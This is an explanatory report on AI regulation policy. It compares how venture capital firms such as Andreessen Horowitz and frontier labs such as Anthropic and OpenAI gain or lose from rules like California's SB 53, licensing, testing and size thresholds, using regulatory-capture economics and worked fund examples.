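# How venture investors and leading AI labs differ in what they gain and lose from AI regulation

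## Venture firms, frontier labs and the rules they dispute

Since 2023, American lawmakers have argued over whether and how to regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence. Venture capital firms, which own shares in many AI startups, have mostly opposed rules on how developers build their models. Some of the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, have asked for such rules. Both groups have a lot of money at stake, and critics of each say this explains its position.

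### The two parties

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors such as pension funds and endowments (its limited partners) and buys shares in many young companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for the failures. The most vocal one on AI policy is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Californian firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, Hays (2024) put its AI investments at billions of dollars across scores of companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called startups "Little Tech", to distinguish them from incumbents (firms already established in a market), and called bad government policy the greatest threat to them.

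*Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*, a podcast by Frazier, Perault and Patja (2025), discusses what the difference in size means in practice. Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, previously worked at Meta, where the policy staff grew from a dozen or two to several hundred. A startup in a16z's portfolio may have no policy staff or general counsel, so the same paperwork takes a much larger share of its time.

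Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples of frontier labs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, which makes them incumbents by any ordinary measure. They became incumbents quickly. Hays described Anthropic as a $19 billion startup in November 2024. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a funding round had valued it at $965 billion by May 2026.

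In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation against the labs. Replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that too many people pretend AI poses no threat, Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it should control. According to Sacks, Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which drives startups and freely available models out of the market. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason had already urged scepticism whenever the head of an incumbent firm asks for more regulation.

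Critics of the investors reason the same way. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* describes a16z's partners as financial managers whose political spending promotes whatever they have invested in. It argues that they want the crypto industry to regulate itself because they hold crypto companies, and want the government to leave AI alone because they hold AI startups. The firm answers that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so unsafe or misleading products would hurt it too.

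### The kinds of rule in dispute

The proposals differ mainly in how early the government steps in. The lightest leave developers alone until someone misuses a model, and the strictest require developers to get government permission before training or releasing one.

a16z prefers use-based regulation, which punishes harmful uses of AI and leaves the building of models unregulated. It penalizes people and companies that use AI to break the law, such as an employer whose hiring software discriminates. The firm states the principle in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* and explains in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* how it would work. Agencies and courts would enforce existing fraud, civil rights and consumer protection law in cases that involve AI, and Congress would fill any gaps the enforcement agencies find.

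A transparency rule makes developers publish how they look for dangers in their models and what they do about them. The leading American example is the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, binds only "large frontier developers". The law defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

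A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has far fewer duties under SB 53. It must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish a short notice with each new model that gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. The a16z roadmap proposes almost the same notice, called "AI model facts", which suggests that the investors would accept some compulsory disclosure. It does not propose requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results.

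An audit rule requires a developer to open its models and records to an independent examiner, who checks the developer's own account. Perault objects that audits cost money and take up the time of employees, who must find documents and arrange meetings. His interviewer, the law professor Kevin Frazier, adds that few people are qualified to audit a frontier model. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal addressed mainly to Congress, would require them. Developers would have six months to hire an evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report and could publish any disagreement with it.

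Liability rules let people recover damages after they are harmed. The dispute is over whether a developer should be liable when someone else misuses its model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for such misuse. How heavy a burden liability is compared with other rules is debatable, because it requires no paperwork before release, but one large judgment could cost a small developer more than years of audits.

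Pre-deployment testing checks a model's safety before release. Mandatory testing applies to every developer whose model exceeds the threshold, and any delay comes just before release, when it hurts the developer most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares mandatory testing to aircraft certification. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a qualified third party test these models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presents unacceptable risks.

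A licensing regime requires every developer within its scope, including newcomers that have yet to release anything, to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in May 2023 for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. Two years later he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*).

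Testing amounts to licensing if failing the test blocks release. If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence must wait, but under the enforcement options in Anthropic's framework it may go ahead unless the agency finds one of four listed violations. In one variant, the agency would have to sue before it could impose anything. Sacks treats the two arrangements as the same and describes models queuing for approval at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

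The parties also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Federal preemption means that a national law displaces state laws. In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would hold the industry back, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Amodei argued against the moratorium. The a16z roadmap would have Congress lead on regulating model development and leave each state to regulate harmful use within its borders. The labs also disagree with each other about preemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's governance plan specifies preemption far more fully than the measurements and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would have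 Congress leave state laws in place unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures.

### Open-weight models and size thresholds

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone may download, run and modify it. People often loosely call such models open source. They matter to venture investors because a startup can build on one without paying to train its own. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks gave the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor as examples, saying that both took the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. A rule that made developers stop releasing such models would therefore affect many companies that never train a frontier model. Amodei says he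 favours rules that leave room for open weights and address their specific risks.

A size threshold is a level of computing power, training cost, revenue or capability below which a rule does not apply. Much of the argument over whom a law protects is about where to set these thresholds, and they have changed over time. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, and invited startups to comment. SB 53 also began with $100 million in revenue, but legislators raised it to $500 million. Anthropic's 2026 framework keeps the $500 million but lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. It also covers developers with less revenue, or none, that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

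### The simple hypothesis and two complications

The hypothesis is that startup investors oppose barriers to entry because they lose from them, while established labs support those barriers because they gain from them. Economists call the labs' supposed tactic raising rivals' costs, in which a firm accepts a burden because it hurts competitors more. If the hypothesis holds, investors should oppose a rule more strongly the more it raises the cost of entering the market, and should object least to rules that punish misuse. Labs should favour rules with high fixed costs, and should want those rules to cover the smaller companies that might overtake them.

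Many labs are themselves venture-funded, which complicates the comparison. According to Hays, a16z has invested in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, praised the company's performance in September 2026 but warned in the same appearance that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI promote could create an oligopoly. An oligopoly that included Anthropic should benefit its shareholders, so Lonsdale's stake alone cannot explain his position.

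Political donations also don't divide neatly between investors and labs. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that it began in 2025 with $100 million and the aim of defeating candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists its main donors as Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. OpenAI's president is therefore on the same side as the investors, while Anthropic has funded groups on the opposite side. Campaign Legal Center treats all these donors as a single industry buying influence.

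Another complication is that many of the disputed rules exempt small firms. Amodei says that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he cites the thresholds as proof. On its face, this is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. SB 53 supports his claim for ordinary startups, since a company with a few dozen employees and no frontier model has no obligations under its safety rules.

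The case is weaker for the few startups that might compete with Anthropic. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED's reporter replied by naming Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars and could cross such thresholds before long. The spending test in Anthropic's framework might catch companies like these even sooner, because they can spend at that rate before they sell much. Perault had made a related point in 2025, saying that AI startups often raise large sums at the outset, so measures based on investment make them look bigger than they are. A spending test is still justified, because a company that can afford to train a dangerous model poses the same danger whatever its revenue, and none of this shows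 that Anthropic chose its numbers to catch rivals. But judging the exemption requires knowing which companies fall just above the thresholds.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **May 2023:** Altman asks Congress for an agency to license powerful AI models.
- **July 2024:** Andreessen and Horowitz publish *The Little Tech Agenda*.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill.
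- **May 2025:** Altman urges senators to avoid regulation that slows American companies.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future announces its first $100 million.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, with Anthropic's endorsement.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic calls for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models.
- **November 2026:** Leading the Future loses the three competitive midterm races it had picked, by Gage's account.

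## What a venture fund gains and loses from AI regulation

Most of the money a venture capital firm invests belongs to other people, and one or two companies usually earn most of a fund's profit. How much a law hurts the fund's investors therefore usually depends more on what it does to those companies than on how many of the fund's startups it burdens.

### How a fund makes money

A venture firm raises a fund from its limited partners, buys shares in startups over the first few years and then waits to sell them. It can sell, or exit, when another company buys the startup or when the startup lists on a stock exchange. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 investors at 681 venture firms. Funds typically last ten years, with three more years of extensions. At the average firm, 53% of exits were acquisitions, 15% stock-market listings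 and 32% failures.

The managers earn a yearly fee, usually 2% of the fund, and carried interest (or carry), a share of the profits that is usually 20%. They put in little of their own money. Carta's *New data* puts the median venture manager's contribution at 1.7% of the fund.

Fund managers collect the fee whether or not the startups succeed. In *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, Metrick and Yasuda (2007) studied 238 private equity funds, a wider class that includes venture funds, and estimated that about 60% of the managers' expected revenue did not depend on performance. So if a rule lowers returns, the limited partners lose first, and much of the managers' loss comes only when they try to raise the next fund.

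Delayed exits can greatly reduce how much a venture firm raises for its next funds. According to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026), fundraising by US venture firms fell by about a third in 2025, from $101.3 billion to $66.1 billion. It had peaked at nearly $223 billion in 2022. The 2025 fall was mainly because limited partners were waiting to get money back from earlier investments before committing more. Anything that delays exits therefore threatens a firm's future fees as well as its carry.

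### A few companies earn most of the money

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they accounted for about half of everything investors got back. The economists had to estimate many missing exit values, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues reported that only 24% of exits lost money, though several said that many of their acquisitions were disguised failures.

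Investors are poor at predicting which startups will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful firm gave each startup when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The average venture firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. In the survey, 47% of firms named the founding team as the most important factor in choosing investments, and a fifth of firms said they make no cash-flow forecasts. The survey did not list regulation as a separate factor, so it can't show how often regulation determines whether a firm invests.

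The a16z funds show the same skew. One company, the data business Databricks, makes up 23% of the net asset value of all a16z's funds, according to McCormick's profile of the firm, *The Power Brokers*. Much of the public information about the funds comes from this profile, which a16z republished to mark its January 2026 fundraising. McCormick is a friendly source. He used to advise a16z's crypto business, and Andreessen is an investor in his fund.

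Fund III, which a16z raised in 2012, invested in Databricks and the crypto exchange Coinbase. By September 2025, a16z valued the fund at 11.3 times what its limited partners had paid in, after fees and counting unsold shares at their estimated value. *Andreessen Horowitz Has Returned at Least $25 Billion Net to Its Backers* (Newcomer, 2025) gave a multiple of 9.4. Not Boring's *a16z*, the full version of McCormick's profile, put the 2021 and 2022 funds at 1.4 and 1.5 times.

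Larger venture funds need their successful companies to be worth more. Anne Martin, who invests in a16z for Wesleyan University, calculated for McCormick that if a $1.6 billion fund owns 8% of a company at exit, the company must be worth $20 billion for that stake to pay back the fund. A16z has now raised $15 billion in a single fundraising round. *A16z Raised 15 Billion as VC Concentrates at the Top* (Walker, 2026), by an analyst at Carta, concludes that this makes sense only if private companies' exit values break every previous record. So although a16z speaks for small startups, its returns depend on some of them becoming very large.

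### A fund of 30 startups

A simplified example shows how much different regulatory burdens would cost a fund. Suppose limited partners put in $375 million. Fees of 2% a year for ten years take $75 million, which leaves $10 million for each of 30 startups. Seventeen return nothing, close to the failure rate that Kerr and colleagues found. Eight return $15 million each, four return $30 million each, and one returns $600 million. All exits come in the eighth year.

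The fund brings in $840 million, 71% of it from one company. The managers keep $93 million of the $465 million profit. The limited partners get $747 million, about twice what they put in.

Suppose a rule lowers each startup's chance of a very large success by a tenth. Ten such funds would then have nine big winners instead of ten. If the company that would have been the tenth winner returns nothing, average proceeds fall by $60 million per fund, but one fund bears the entire $600 million loss. That fund brings in $240 million, which is less than its limited partners put in, so its managers earn no carry.

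A one-year delay leaves the proceeds at $840 million. If the limited partners could have earned 10% elsewhere during that year, those proceeds are worth $764 million at the original exit date.

If compliance costs each startup a fixed $100,000 a year for eight years, the total across the fund is $24 million. Startups that fail early would pay for fewer years, but money spent early also forgoes more interest, and these two effects roughly cancel. This assumes the fund bears the whole cost, although other shareholders would bear some of it.

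| Effect of the rule | Value of proceeds | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $840 million | – | – |
| Chance of a very large success falls by a tenth | $780 million | $60 million | 7.1% |
| Every exit comes a year late | $764 million | $76 million | 9.1% |
| Each startup pays $100,000 a year | $816 million | $24 million | 2.9% |

On these numbers delay costs the most, but that assumes the companies don't grow during the extra year. If they grow by 10%, the delay costs nothing. Limited partners are often happy to wait for a company that is growing. When a16z offered to buy out early investors' interests in Databricks and the payments company Stripe, all 30 refused, according to the firm's Jen Kha, quoted in Not Boring. A delay has its full effect when a company can't sell its product in the meantime, for example because it is waiting for a licence. Otherwise, losing the chance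 of a big winner matters most, because later growth can't make up for it.

Merger policy may affect the timing of more exits than AI policy does. Acquisitions are the most common exit, and Andreessen and Horowitz complained in 2024 that regulators were blocking large companies from buying startups. Such restrictions could delay exits across a whole fund, including those from companies that have nothing to do with AI.

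The compliance cost looks minor here, since $100,000 a year is only 1% of a $10 million investment. It would have to reach $250,000 per startup each year to match the lost chance of a winner. But speedrun, a16z's programme for new companies, invests at most $1 million in each, so the same cost would take at least a tenth of the money every year. A startup that runs out of cash before it has tested its idea can't become the winner, so a fixed cost can also lower the chance of a very large success.

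The timing of a startup's costs also matters. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It is worth $100 on average, so nobody should fund it. Suppose a trial can first identify the one project in ten whose real chance of success is 10%. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after costs. Since one in ten projects passes, the trial is worth running at any price below $89.

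If the trial in their example costs $80 and compliance costs $10, the investor's decision depends on when the $10 is due. If every project must pay it before the trial, the total cost is $90 and the investor doesn't invest. If only projects that pass the trial must pay it, the trial is still worth $88 and the investor goes ahead. On this reasoning, venture investors should care a great deal about size thresholds, which postpone costs until a company has shown that it works.

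### Holdings with different interests

AI companies do not all want the same rules, so a fund's holdings can be divided into three groups: startups that build products on other companies' models, startups that train their own, and startups that sell protection or compliance services.

Companies that build on others' models gain when labs compete on price or release open-weight models. Cluely, an a16z-backed startup that promised to help its users "cheat on everything", pitched investors on the assumption that models were becoming interchangeable, so finding customers would matter more than having the best technology.

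The companies in a venture fund's portfolio are directly subject to rules on harmful use, but seldom to rules on frontier models. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 investments by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) for The Midas Project, a critic of the firm. They include AI companion apps that Johnston links to suicide, and Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts for advertisers. Johnston picked the most notorious cases, so the survey is weak evidence about a16z's typical investment. But these cases make the firm's preference for use-based regulation harder to explain as simple self-interest, because strict enforcement of consumer law would hurt these companies far more than a frontier safety law would. Johnston argues that a16z wants lax regulation in general and would profit from it.

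Startups that train their own models have the most to lose from licensing and pre-deployment testing, which could delay their first product while they have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence is among the ten most valuable companies in a16z's third late-stage fund, and Thinking Machines is in the top ten of the fourth. Both funds also hold shares in OpenAI. Perault's argument that compliance weighs more heavily on small firms, which also appears in his *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (Technology Policy Institute, 2025), is plausible for these startups. But their interests may change once they have a licence, because the requirement then makes it harder for new competitors to enter. That benefits investors who still own their shares.

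Regulation can benefit companies that sell security, testing, compliance or insurance by creating customers for them. The cloud-security company Wiz, which is in the top ten of both late-stage funds, might benefit if the law made developers protect their models better. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz gave a clearer example, a crypto bank backed by a16z that handles anti-money-laundering requirements for AI agents. The bank partly sells help with regulation. But no company in either top ten specialises in auditing AI models or insuring against their failures, so this group probably matters little to a16z's overall position.

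Suppose the most successful startup in the worked example sold model testing, and a testing mandate raised its exit value by a tenth. The fund would gain $60 million, more than twice what the other 29 startups would spend on compliance over ten years at $100,000 a year each. A fund's financial interest in a rule depends mostly on how the rule affects its largest holding, so counting how many of its startups gain or lose can be misleading.

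Databricks, a16z's largest holding, has annualized revenue above $4.8 billion, more than nine times the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. It would become a large frontier developer under that law if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

The firm's newest funds also lean towards large companies. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) lists $6.75 billion for growth investments, about 45% of the $15 billion total, and $1.7 billion each for AI applications and infrastructure. The 70 companies in the latest speedrun group, at up to $1 million each, would take less than half a percent of the total, so they matter to the firm mainly as a source of future winners.

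### Can frontier rules hurt startups they do not cover?

Most startups will never train a frontier model, but their investors may still care about rules for companies that do. One reason, according to a16z, is that obligations add up. In a16z's *Inside Little Tech*, Andrew Chen, who runs speedrun, describes teams of two or three people working at a kitchen table with no time to follow policy. His interviewer, Perault, lists what such a team faces in California, including privacy law, rules on disclosing training data, and SB 53. The point that obligations add up is reasonable, but SB 53 does not belong on the list because its safety rules do not cover such teams.

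Frontier rules could still affect these startups indirectly, most obviously if labs raise prices to cover compliance, but the increases would probably be small. If a lab with $500 million in revenue spent $10 million a year on compliance and passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 2%, and a startup with a $1 million yearly model bill would pay $20,000 more. A larger lab could spread the same cost over more sales. A rule that kept a cheaper model off the market for months could cost startups much more, so the concern is a stronger argument against mandatory approval than against transparency rules.

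Rules might also leave startups with fewer model suppliers. Perault warns of a regulated monopoly in which a handful of companies have the exclusive right to build models. A licensing regime or a rule that discouraged open-weight releases could move the market in that direction. SB 53 grants no such right. The market is also concentrating for other reasons. Mayfield's *The AI Power Law Era* (2026), a venture firm's summary of industry data, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took 65% of all US venture capital invested in the first quarter of 2026. The cost of training frontier models is a simpler explanation for this concentration than California's reporting duties, though regulation could add to it.

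Another worry is that later investors who expect heavy regulation may refuse to fund a startup's next round. The aggregate figures show no sign of this so far. In the same quarter, which began about three months after California enacted SB 53, AI companies received 89% of US venture deal value. Even without the three giant deals, AI took roughly two-thirds of what remained, or more than $60 billion. It also took a16z just over three months to raise its $15 billion from limited partners. Investors may have expected Washington to override the states, and these totals can't show what would have happened without the law, but they do make it hard to argue that SB 53 has driven money away from AI in general.

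Better evidence would compare similar startups with and without a given rule. Perault said in 2025 that there had been relatively few such studies even of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, although he mentioned several reports by the economist Liad Wagman. He also doubted that anyone would properly measure the EU AI Act's effect. Describing his own job, he said a16z would be more effective if it could find evidence for the ideas it already had. That is ordinary for an advocate, but it is a reason to look for studies the firm did not choose.

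The remaining worry is that companies will hold back to avoid crossing a regulatory threshold, or that investors will pay less for companies likely to cross one. This matters to venture funds because the winners they need are often big enough to cross. At Databricks' ratio of price to revenue, a company worth $20 billion would have revenue of about $700 million, above SB 53's revenue threshold. If it also trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Hardly any investor would give up a $20 billion exit to avoid that. A licence requirement could matter more. If it kept the winner in the worked example from selling its product for a year, and the company didn't grow in that time, the fund would lose about $55 million, even if the requirement didn't affect the other 29 startups.

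## When regulation protects established firms

A rule that burdens startups does not necessarily help their larger competitors, which usually have to obey it too. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a firm gains from a rule that also raises its own costs. The conditions they identified fit some AI rules much better than others.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

The best-known account of how regulation protects established firms is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He accepted that governments also force some rules on unwilling firms, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought these were exceptions.

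Stigler argued that most politically powerful industries ask for restrictions instead of cash because cash attracts newcomers who enter the industry to collect it. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though by his reckoning $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

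Stigler also tested whether rules follow economic interests. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where the average rail journey was long and trucks therefore competed less with trains. They were also looser where the roads were good, as a government worried about road damage would choose. So even in his data, private interests and a legitimate public reason both helped to explain the rules.

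Stigler's figures also include a case where regulation favoured small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. He argued that this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, where only sales count. That part of his theory gets less attention, but it fits the small-firm exemptions in AI laws rather well. Fifty years later, an otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket criticised the article's most famous line, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", as an overclaim.

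Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) extended Stigler's account to people who want a rule because they believe in it, about whom Stigler had said little. Yandle had joined a White House economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for a day. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when the public was already worried about a real problem, as it was about alcohol.

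Marc Andreessen has since applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to supporters of AI regulation. But the Baptists could still be right about alcohol, and a rule may be worth having even if somebody profits from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". One crude feature is that it sorts supporters into believers and profiteers, when the head of an AI lab could easily be both.

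### Protection by design and protection as a side effect

A rule can protect large firms even if nobody meant it to. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two American examples, reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Peltzman accepts that rules like these may do more good than harm.

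Lawmakers can remove this protection more easily if it is a side effect of a rule than if large firms sought it. If it is a side effect, lawmakers can exempt small firms or simplify the rule, and large firms have little reason to object. Large firms that sought the protection would probably oppose an exemption, or at least try to keep it from covering the rivals they fear.

The details of a rule sometimes reveal its purpose. Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does the same damage to the road either way, so the difference is hard to explain except by the railways' interest. The purpose of a rule is rarely this clear. Most AI proposals that would burden small developers also have a plausible safety reason, and it is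 impossible to tell from their wording alone whether the motive was safety or protecting established firms.

### When a firm gains although it also pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, whereas in a price war the dominant firm must lose money first and hope to recover it later. The strategy works even if the rivals survive, because they produce less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or sell more.

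Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) rises, they supply less, and the dominant firm can sell the same amount as before at a higher price. It is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In simplified notation, the price increase is:

*price increase = rivals' cost increase ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × F))*

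Here D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, S is the percentage by which rivals expand output for the same price rise, and F is the rivals' share of the market. Suppose D is 0.5, S is 2 and rivals hold 40% of the market. If a rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit, the price can rise by about 62 cents, so the dominant firm profits as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If customers are more willing to go without the product, so that D is 2, the price can rise by only about 29 cents.

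But much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it doesn't make serving another customer more expensive. In the model, a fixed cost affects prices only if it makes some rivals close or stay out of the market.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* that a firm gains from a higher fixed cost if the cost drives out a competitor and the extra profit from having one fewer competitor exceeds the firm's own added cost. The firm can gain even if it pays more than its rivals do, which is typically not possible with costs that rise with output. The result depends on the competitor leaving. If every firm stays, each one's profit falls by the amount of its added cost.

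### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

If a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in annual revenue spends 10% of its revenue to comply, and a company with $50 billion spends 0.01%.

Suppose the small company made $4 million a year in profit before the rule. It would now lose $1 million a year, so it closes. Suppose also that the large company keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. If $20 million of the small company's sales move to the large one, the large company earns another $6 million, pays its $5 million bill and comes out $1 million ahead. If only $10 million of sales move, it earns another $3 million and is $2 million worse off. It breaks even at about $17 million, a third of the small company's former sales.

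A gain of $1 million is negligible to a company with $50 billion in revenue, so it has little reason to lobby for a rule to remove a competitor this small. It has much more reason to worry about the rare startup that might replace it. If the same rule lowered by one percentage point the chance that some newcomer would take $5 billion of its yearly sales, the expected benefit would be $15 million a year, three times the bill. The established firm therefore gains by preventing the same few big successes that venture funds depend on, so their interests conflict more sharply than the size of the average startup would suggest.

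The large company's bill could also be higher than the small one's, since it releases more models and has more to document. At $50 million a year, it would still pay only 0.1% of its revenue, but it couldn't recover the money even by taking all of the small company's customers. It could recover the money only if the rule also held back larger competitors or let it raise prices slightly.

### What a size threshold changes

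If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and stays in business. The large one still pays $5 million, but the rule no longer protects it from the small company's competition.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue paid, no threshold | Share paid with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
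| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exempt competitors now have the advantage, but a bill of 0.01% of revenue hardly slows the large company down. The exemption is worth much more if the rule causes delay. Suppose a mandatory test holds back a new model that would have added $1 billion a month in sales. At the same 30% margin, each month of delay costs the large company $300 million, sixty times the yearly paperwork bill, while its exempt competitors can release their models and try to win its customers. It would be odd for an established firm to ask for this kind of rule with a high threshold on purely commercial grounds.

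A company just below the revenue threshold has a reason to stay there. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, it earns an extra $600,000 in profit but takes on a $5 million bill. It is worse off until revenue reaches about $516 million. A company growing by 2% a year would take more than a year and a half to recover, and might prefer to stop growing or to sell itself. A company that doubles its revenue every year would recover in under three weeks. Successful AI startups tend to grow quickly, so a modest bill should seldom hold them back.

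The table also shows that a threshold shifts the heaviest burden from the smallest companies to those just above it. These companies pay a hundred times the share of revenue that the giant pays. This is a real disadvantage for a mid-sized challenger, but a cost of 1% of revenue is bearable.

Revenue thresholds can catch companies that look small. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act both set theirs at $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors. A frontier startup with a rich corporate backer could therefore exceed the threshold before it has sold anything.

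### Which firms pay most in practice

American data show a pattern close to the one in the table. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures how much firms spend on employees who deal with regulation. It combines ratings of how closely 19,636 job tasks relate to regulation with government wage data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On the paper's strictest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

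Relative to their size, firms with around 500 employees carried the heaviest burden, about 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found support for the explanation that exemptions shield small firms, so the burden rises as firms outgrow them. They also found support for the idea that firms above 500 employees can spread fixed costs over more staff and hire specialists, so the burden falls again. They found no sign that uneven enforcement played a sizable role.

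This counts against the claim that regulation always hits the smallest companies hardest, but the measure misses some of what startups complain about. It omits payments to outside lawyers, whom companies without legal staff rely on, and does not separately measure the one-off effort of learning the rules. It also cannot count companies that never started because of the rules. Because it covers regulation in all industries, it is better evidence of how the burden generally varies with company size than of the burden of any AI law.

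### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best-studied recent case in technology is the GDPR, which became enforceable in May 2018. It applies to any company that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based.

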